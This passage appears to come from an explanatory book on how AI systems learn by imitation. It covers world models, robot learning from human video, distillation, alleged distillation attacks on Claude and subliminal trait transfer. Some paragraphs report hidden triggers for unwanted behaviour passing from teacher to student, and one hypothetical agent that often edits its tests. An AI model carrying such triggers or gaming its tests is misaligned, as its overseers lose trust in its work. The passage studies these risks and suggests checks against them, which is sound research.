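Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained such a model at Meta on ordinary web video. To check whether its action codes simply copied the next frame, they spliced unrelated videos together. If the codes had contained the next frame, the model would have predicted the new scene easily, but its prediction error at least doubled at the cut. Codes made of continuous numbers could represent a man walking into a room, while codes from a fixed list, the more common choice, produced a vague blob.

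People, animals and cars share no body plan, so the model learned codes that refer to places in the picture. Its code for a man walking left meant roughly "whatever is here moves left". When Garrido and colleagues applied that code to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left.

To use the codes for a robot arm, they trained a small network to translate the arm's real commands into codes. The network also needed the scene as input, because the same movement looks different from another camera position. With this network, the world model could plan how to move the arm to a target about as well as a similar model trained on real commands from the start, although a more specialised model did better. Training on more web video improved the world model's predictions but had no clear effect on planning, perhaps because moving an arm to a target is too simple to need it.

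A code learned from video alone can also capture changes that aren't actions. If leaves blowing in the background alter more of the picture than a hand does, a small code will predict the next frame better by describing the leaves. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) found that a standard latent action model performed poorly in such scenes, and that adding a few true action labels during training helped. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) explains this mathematically for a simplified linear model, in which training the code to predict the true action removes the noise from it.

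### Practising inside a learned model

The VPT agent learned to find diamonds by playing over a million games. A robot or an agent with access to a live database can't practise so freely. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that practises inside a world model instead.

Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the next frames of Minecraft recordings from the previous frames and the player's actions. It then learns to clone the players and to predict when they will complete a task. To practise, it starts from a recorded situation, chooses an action, generates the next frame and continues from there. Reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to predicted success, again with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy. Dreamer 4 does not play the real game until the final test.

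Its recordings were the contractors' games from the VPT project, 2,541 hours in all, complete with their actions.

| | Practice in the real game | Time per test | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 1.3 million episodes | 10 minutes | over 80% | almost 20% |
| Dreamer 4 | none | 60 minutes | 29% | 0.7% |
| Human players | – | 10 minutes | 57% | 15% |

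Agents with real practice still did far better. Dreamer 4 was the first agent without it to find any diamonds, but it found them in only 0.7% of test episodes, or about seven of 1,000. The VPT agent trained only by cloning got sticks in 53% of episodes and seldom got anything more advanced.

Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 beat the VPT agent with a hundredth of the data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours that the VPT team found, but the team trained on about 70,000, so the ratio is closer to 1 in 28. The VPT agent also lacked the prompts that led Dreamer 4 through the intermediate tasks. The fairest comparison is between Dreamer 4's policy before and after practice. Practice made the policy faster and more reliable, and helped most with the hardest items.

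A further experiment tested how many of the recordings need to include actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model's predictions improved 85% to 100% as much as they did with actions for every hour, depending on the measure of picture quality. When the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted their effects fairly well in two very different regions, for which it had only unlabelled video. A world model can apparently learn most of how a world works from video without actions. But the agent that found diamonds had the actions for every hour, so nobody has shown that 100 hours would be enough for that.

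### A different body

Both Minecraft agents used the same keys as the people they learned from, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't repeat what a hand does. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, point out that any talk of imitation assumes some mapping between the demonstrator and the imitator. For two animals of the same species, the obvious mapping is left arm to left arm. The *correspondence problem* is to find a mapping when the bodies differ or allow different actions.

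The problem also arises in software. An agent that can only type has a command with the same effect as a programmer's click on "Run tests". It has no equivalent for dragging a window aside to see the file behind it, and doesn't need one. Emulation makes the problem easier, since only the results have to match.

For robots, one solution is to calculate the mapping from human movements to robot actions. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of human video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of the wrist and 21 points on the hand, then converted them into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. The policy trained on these movements, then on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. The full training process improved the average success rate by 54% over a policy without this preparation. Performance rose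 steadily as the human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

Latent actions remove the need to track the hand. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) learned a latent-action code from 23,300 hours of first-person video and trained a policy to predict it on up to 5,000 hours. They then trained the same network to predict a robot's real actions, using 250 hours of robot data, and finally trained it on each task. The robot succeeded in 55% of trials with no human video, 63% with 1,000 hours, 80% with 3,000 and 85% with 5,000. Extra training on the robot data alone didn't help. The test had only 60 trials, so the rise from 80% to 85% is three more successes, but the overall gain is large.

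When Xiang and colleagues used hand tracking in place of the codes, success fell back to 55% at 5,000 hours. They suggest that the tracker made too many errors when hands were hidden or the camera moved. The evidence against hand tracking is inconclusive, because results with it kept improving in Zheng and colleagues' experiment at four times that scale. Their data included 829 hours with much more accurate tracking, so label quality may matter more than the choice between the two methods.

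*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats people as one more kind of robot. In one test, the robot's own data showed how to put eggs in cartons, and only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Adding the videos raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. The gains depended on earlier training with many tasks, places and types of robot, and human video didn't help when the model had little or no such training. As this training increased, the model's internal representations of people and robots became more alike.

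Even then, Kareer and colleagues couldn't reliably tell from the videos how far a person's hand was open, so the robot had to learn from robot data when to close its gripper. Most of these systems still need some experience of the learner's own body. An exception is EgoZero, which learned from smart glasses with no robot data and succeeded in 70% of trials on seven tasks, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026).

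### The missing reasoning

A finished proof, like the published repair, leaves out the failed attempts. Even a full recording of the work wouldn't show why someone made each attempt or what convinced them to give it up.

The obvious remedy is to have people explain what they are doing as they do it, and the evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Baker and colleagues gave their Minecraft agent transcripts of what players said in the videos, which made it slightly responsive to instructions. In Kareer and colleagues' tests, annotators described each short step, such as "pick up the spice bottle". On the two tasks where they tested this, the robot did best when it learned both the descriptions and the movements from people. But describing a step doesn't explain it, and most existing text and video contains neither descriptions nor explanations.

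Another remedy is to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer train of thought. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and steps that could have led from one part of a passage to the next. Like an inverse dynamics model, it could use what came afterwards. They then trained a small model on the passages with these thoughts inserted.

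On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model trained on the original text scored 5.7%, one trained on the text with added thoughts scored 25.4%, and one trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the text scored 19.4%. Paraphrasing alone therefore produced about 70% of the gain, and some of the gain may be knowledge that came from GPT-4o-mini. The small model also improved over three rounds when it wrote the thoughts itself. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) found that training a model on reconstructed thoughts behind legal texts raised its score on science and technology questions by 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that it partly learned a general way of reasoning.

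Reconstruction produces plausible steps behind a text, but they may not be the ones its author took. It is also likely to leave out the author's mistakes, because a model that can see the correct line of code can explain why it is correct without inventing the wrong guesses that came first. Those guesses would be useful to a seed AI, which will have to recover from its own.

The most speculative remedy is to record the brain. The essay *WBE and DRL* proposes using brain scans and eye tracking as extra labels. A network would learn its usual task and also learn to match human brain activity:

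total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch with the brain recording

The aim is to learn what human brains have in common, without copying any particular one. For example, a network learning to drive could also learn to predict where drivers look, so it wouldn't have to discover on its own which parts of the scene matter. According to the essay, such methods haven't necessarily set records, and ordinary training with much more data probably usually works better.

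Later results fit that assessment. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) trained speech models to predict the brain scans of people listening to language, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) combined scans from several people. With enough data, this only matched training on a language model's internal representations, which are far easier to get than brain scans. Both papers study speech understanding, so they are not evidence that a scan can supply the reasoning behind a proof.

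### When a step has to change

A system that has learned only the visible part of a skill can seem competent until one of the steps has to change. Hafner and colleagues found an example when they asked a person to play inside several Minecraft world models. In the large version of Oasis, the player would place a few blocks and the model would fill in large structures that nobody had built. It could continue a familiar scene convincingly, but the result didn't match what the player had done. The player completed 5 of 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4.

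Kareer and colleagues' robot had a similar weakness. Before it learned from the sorting videos, it could handle eggs but put them into the cartons at random. In another task, when only the part that chose the next step had learned from people, the part that controlled the arm sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by taking a bottle already on the tray.

A coding agent trained on finished repairs might write a good one-line leap-year fix for a calendar program. But if the program stores its dates as text and the usual line doesn't work, the agent needs to know what the line was for and what to try next. Its builder could test this by changing one step of a familiar repair, such as by removing the usual date library, and checking whether the agent adjusts the later steps that depended on it. If the agent fails, the lack of the programmer's reasoning in the records may not be the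 cause, because causal confusion or too little variety in the records could have the same effect. To find out, the builder could train a second agent on the same repairs with the programmer's reasoning included, and give both agents the altered task.

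## Copying a more capable AI model

When the demonstrator is another language model, some of the problems with human records go away. It uses the same commands as the learner, every action is recorded, and the demonstrator can write out its reasoning. It can also correct the learner's mistakes throughout training.

*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Other developers use it to learn from a model whose file they can't copy.

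### Probabilities or text

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Suppose the teacher is repairing the calendar program and gives a 60% probability to opening the date file, 30% to running the failing test and 10% to a search. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities gets all three numbers from this situation. If it trains on the teacher's text instead, it gets a single command, most likely the one that opens the date file, and would need many samples from the same situation to estimate the probabilities.

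With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two losses are

from probabilities: −Σₐ p(a | s) log q(a | s)

from text: −log q(a | s), with the action a drawn from p

The second is the behavioural cloning loss. Averaged over many samples, it equals the first, so both methods train towards the same student, but text gives a noisier signal.

A teacher model's probabilities are harder to get and to handle than its text. The main obstacle is that companies selling access to a closed model usually show customers only its text. A vocabulary can also have 50,000 tokens, so developers often keep the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens at each step. The teacher and student also need to divide text into tokens in much the same way.

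### Covering every answer or settling on one

The usual measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Ortega's theorem. It has two versions, depending on which model comes first:

forward: D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

reverse: D(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)]

The choice matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher has two good ways to repair the calendar. It corrects the date function in 49.5% of attempts and replaces it with a library call in another 49.5%. In the remaining 1% it mixes the two, and the program breaks. A small student that can't keep the two repairs apart can either attempt both and often mix them, or stick to one.

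| | Correct the function | Use the library | Broken mixture | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student that attempts both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Student that sticks to one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward version ranks the first student higher, although 40% of that student's repairs are broken. It weights each answer by how often the teacher gives it, so it heavily penalizes a student that almost never uses the library but only lightly penalizes broken mixtures, which the teacher rarely produces. The reverse version weights each answer by how often the student gives it, so it heavily penalizes broken mixtures and barely penalizes ignoring the library. Researchers call the forward version *mode-covering* and the reverse version *mode-seeking*, where a mode is one of the teacher's common answers.

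Training on the teacher's text minimises the forward divergence, because the loss differs from it only by an amount the student can't change. Reverse divergence suits a small student that has to be reliable, but it makes the student's output less varied, which could hurt a seed AI when its one method fails and it needs another.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from its teacher's text never sees how to recover from its own mistakes, the usual weakness of a cloned policy. *On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's remedy to language models by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts:

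1. The student attempts a task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a penalty of ln q − ln p.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the penalty is ln 50, or about 3.9. If both gave it 0.9, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's choices is the reverse KL divergence.

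In one test in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used a teacher and student of the same size. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the teacher scored 20.5% after training on such problems, and the student started at 14.4%. The distilled students outscored the teacher, and those that learned from their own attempts did best. A student that copies a teacher can therefore exceed the teacher's score, at least when the two are the same size.

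*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, gives an example of these grades. The correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan was zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The heavy penalties fell on the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before.

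The company then measured the savings on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition with 30 problems a year. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 60% after imitating a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% using about 77,000 more prompts. Thinking Machines estimated that plain imitation would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to get there, and 9 to 30 times as much computing. The lower figure applies when somebody has already paid for the teacher's answers. The estimate extrapolates a trend, but the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, had measured a similar saving:

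| Training of a small Qwen3 model | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's text | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These figures exclude the computing used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model into a copy of the original. Distillation took fewer than 10 training steps to recover what reinforcement learning had learned in 70, and used 50 to 100 times less computing overall. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning mostly consists of searching for a good strategy, and a student with a teacher can skip the search. This would make a capable peer very valuable to a seed AI, but only for strategies the peer has already found.

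If the student never writes anything the teacher might have written, it can learn little from the teacher's grades, so Thinking Machines began with ordinary imitation. The company calls the grades "unhackable" because a low penalty always means the teacher considers the behaviour likely. However, the student also gets a low penalty for a mistake the teacher would have made.

A teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student, or even a different model. When Thinking Machines trained an assistant on company documents, the assistant's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from an earlier version of the assistant raised the instruction score to 83%, and the document score rose further, to 41%. A student can also have several teachers. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), more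 than ten specialised models graded the attempts of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model from the chip company NVIDIA.

### Style without ability

Early attempts to copy a leading model were much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. The copies looked excellent at first, with paid raters judging about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

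Tests of specific abilities gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it imitated ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Coding and general knowledge didn't improve either, and training on more conversations didn't help.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explained a machine learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong, which raters who didn't know the subject could easily miss.

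Gudibande and colleagues argued that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little to the knowledge a model gets from pretraining. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, the student may learn to guess confidently. Copying a narrow ability worked better. After the same model trained on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing over half the gap with ChatGPT.

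"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that open models needed better pretraining more than they needed imitation. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but the paper tested only one kind of demonstration, finished answers.

### Copying the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gave student models something better to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very large model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. During training, the model began to check its work and try other approaches, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

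DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, curated with its finished reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models by plain imitation. These models did better than small models that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). In one of the comparisons, both models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with far less data. They had R1 solve all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate the solutions, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared this model with three that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning.

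| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| DAPO, reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, reinforcement learning | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |

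The comparison makes distillation look somewhat better than it is. R1's solutions contain the results of a search that DeepSeek had already done, and the distilled model wrote much longer answers, averaging about 14,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem compared with 7,900 for DAPO. But copied style is unlikely to explain the improvement on science questions, because the student had imitated only maths solutions.

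The models trained by reinforcement learning mostly worked through a fixed plan, much like the base model. The distilled model often hesitated, went back over earlier steps and switched methods, and it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" about as often as R1. When Hu and colleagues prevented it from writing these words, its scores fell but stayed comparable. It still expressed changes of approach in other ways, so it had apparently learned the habit of changing approach as well as the words that signal it.

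Three differences could explain why this worked and the imitation of ChatGPT didn't, but nobody has tested them by changing one at a time. First, R1's text included the false starts and corrections that finished answers leave out. Second, the base model was much stronger. Before any distillation, it could solve 47% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, so it already had much of the mathematics and needed a better way of using it. Third, the training problems closely resembled the main tests, and imitation had worked under that condition in 2023 too. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because 920 solutions come to roughly 13 million tokens, judging by the length of the distilled model's answers. That is less than a tenth of Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset.

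The results also suggest why a small model may gain more from copying than from its own practice. Qwen2.5-32B almost never wrote "alternatively", so reinforcement learning had very few instances to reinforce. DeepSeek's far larger model developed such habits by itself, and the smaller model could then learn them from a few hundred examples.

### How far followers can catch up

If 920 solutions can have this much effect, a company could save a lot of money by copying a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, copied its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with them. Some of DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, much as Ruan and colleagues reconstructed the thinking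 behind web pages. Others allegedly had Claude grade answers, which lets a company use a closed model's grades as rewards when training its own. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The accusations grew during 2026. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic blamed people linked to Alibaba for another 28.8 million conversations with Claude (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

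TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that the three companies Anthropic named in February didn't immediately respond. A reply came through Chinese state media in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

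Tian's point about the technique is correct, but it doesn't address the charge of using fraudulent accounts. It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic says that the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it has published only counts of exchanges, not measurements of what a model gained from them. Anthropic is also a competitor, and it uses the same argument to support restrictions on chip exports to China. The counts are a poor guide to the benefit, since Hu and colleagues needed only 920 examples for a large improvement, and even DeepSeek, with the smallest share, had about 150,000 exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures don't show how much China's AI sector owes to distillation.

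Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American leaders on average since 2023, according to an analysis on the national security website Just Security. The analysis also cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get so close with much less computing power. A steady lag would fit companies that copy each new leader, but it would also fit companies that do their own research with fewer chips. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied exchanges, and no company has published such a test.

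### Traits nobody selected

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that its builder never meant to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model instructions saying that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instructions about owls. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

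They called this *subliminal learning*, and found it only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ be the parameters that both start with, and suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change d, so that its parameters are θ + d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives that shows how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

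ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Lists of numbers can move the student towards the teacher just as a text about owls can. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the argument fails.

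The calculation doesn't predict how much of the trait transfers, and it fits the owl experiment only loosely, because instructions change a model's input and not its parameters. The effect is also inconsistent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complicated trait, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

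Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the training method. Many experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the prompt opened with the same sentence as in training, and in 13% without that sentence.

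Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Lower ranks need larger training steps, and once the researchers tuned the step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. Penalties that kept the student close to its starting point also increased transfer. So did more data, and with enough of it even full training passed on the preference. The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA, and a developer can't rely on gentle fine-tuning to keep unwanted traits out.

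A shared starting point is also less necessary than it first seemed. Traits can pass between models without one, though far more weakly than between closely related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students showed the preference more strongly than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one percentage point. The difference was smaller in a second family, OLMo.

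Builders who use on-policy distillation have another reason to be careful, because filtering the training text doesn't remove what the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the students wrote the training text themselves and the teacher supplied only probabilities. The students still picked up the teacher's preference for an animal, even though the experimenters had screened the text for mentions of that animal.

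Most of these experiments use harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. A seed AI that learns from its close relatives would be especially vulnerable to picking up such traits.

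### Checking a copy

Suppose a coding model has taught the calendar agent to repair software, and reviewers like the agent's clear explanations. Their approval is weak evidence of skill, because raters also liked the copies that Gudibande and colleagues studied. The builder should test the agent, both before and after distillation, on the same set of repairs, all unlike any in the teacher's examples. If the new version explains its work better but fixes no more bugs, it has copied mostly style.

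Inherited traits are harder to find because the builder may not know what to look for. Direct questions can miss them. When asked for a favourite animal, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they mentioned the teacher's favourite when asked for a short story. The builder should therefore also test the agent on ordinary work, and under several different prompts, since changing the prompt can hide a trait. If the agent does something odd, such as often editing the tests, the builder can help find the cause by training a control student, like Tang and colleagues', on the same tasks with a teacher that doesn't edit tests. If the control student also edits tests, the habit probably came from the tasks or the training method, and replacing the teacher won't remove it.

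## Surpassing the demonstrators

Verma argued against imitation partly because a perfect copy of one programmer can do no better than that programmer. But most learners copy many people, and few learn only by copying. Some methods of surpassing the demonstrators need only more recordings, while others need feedback that recordings don't contain.

### Outvoting mistakes

Suppose a chess position offers one good move and one bad one, and each player has a 60% chance of finding the good one. When three players vote, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

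0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If each player is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of eleven players is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If they all learned from the same book and go wrong in the same positions, the majority is still right 60% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each player is wrong more often than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three has a 35% chance.

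A cloned policy can take such a vote by itself, because it learns how often its demonstrators chose each action. Whether it benefits depends on how it then chooses. If it plays each move as often as they did, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the *temperature* τ shifts its choices towards the most common move by replacing the learned probabilities q with

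q_τ(a) = q(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b q(b)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the move probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% become 78.6%, 20.7% and 0.7%. Close to zero, the policy almost always plays the most common move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated below a set limit. The models saw the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95% against one rated 1000.

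Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. Stockfish estimated that the low temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, but different players blunder in different positions, so the most common move tends to avoid one.

A third model, which copied players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't explained by random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the recorded moves varied less when the data included stronger players. Three datasets are not much evidence, though, and a model with only 50 million parameters that isn't given the board position may be unable to get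 far past 1500 whomever it copies. Zhang and colleagues add that the models that surpassed their players did so only by removing errors, which is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

A seed AI that learns from programmers could remove careless slips by following the majority, because slips vary from person to person, but it would still copy common misconceptions. If most programmers treat every fourth year as a leap year, the AI's calendar will wrongly include 29 February 2100.

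### Combining specialists

The learner can still get the leap-year rule right if the programmers who know it also write most of the date code. Take two programmers, A and B. Let r_A and r_B be their chances of solving a given problem, and g_A and g_B their shares of the recorded solutions to it. A policy that copies both in those proportions has an average score of

½(R_A + R_B) + ½ E[(r_A − r_B)(g_A − g_B)]

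where R_A and R_B are the programmers' own average scores and E is the average over all problems. The last term is positive if the better programmer for a problem tends to have supplied more of its recorded solutions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove that a copy of two experts can't beat both of them unless this term is positive. An invented example shows how much it can add:

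| | Date bugs | Database bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Programmer B | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Copy, if each supplied half the solutions in both fields | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy, if each supplied 80% of the solutions in their own field | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Abreu and colleagues tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so that the model couldn't already know the facts. When the experts made independent mistakes, a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20% of the facts. The right answer didn't need a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. In a second test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy.

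In both tests, at least one expert knew each answer. A harder test required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, working out where the author of a date library was born might require one expert's knowledge of who wrote it and another's knowledge of that person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on all the individual facts and on 80,000 combined facts that single experts did know. On combinations across experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It could recall nearly all the individual facts, so the difficulty was in combining them.

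The score rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Writing it down splits the question into two, each of which some expert could have answered, and this is easier for a copier. This is one reason to expect language models that reason in writing to produce more new combinations than ones that answer immediately.

A learner could gain a lot by combining what different people know, since nobody is an expert in everything. But Abreu and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. In their experiment, the data already contained every fact and the method of linking two facts.

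### Speed, tools and copies

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that imitation wouldn't keep an AI system at about human level, a limit that would offer some protection against systems too capable for people to control. One reason is that language models imitate almost everyone who has written anything, so they can plan with a breadth of knowledge that no single person has.

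The other reasons Bengio and colleagues give would apply even to a copy of one person. A computer can carry out that person's plans much faster, run searches the person couldn't do mentally and write new tools for itself. Millions of copies can also exchange information quickly, whereas people are limited to speech and writing and have to overcome differences between individuals. They conclude that being able to copy itself may be enough to take an imitator past human capabilities.

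This is convincing for the amount of work a system can do. A thousand copies of the programmer could repair a thousand calendars while she repaired one. It is less convincing for a problem she could never solve. If one attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, but if the chance is zero, no number of attempts is enough. Voting among identical copies doesn't correct their shared mistakes either, because it has much the same effect as sampling from one copy at a lower temperature.

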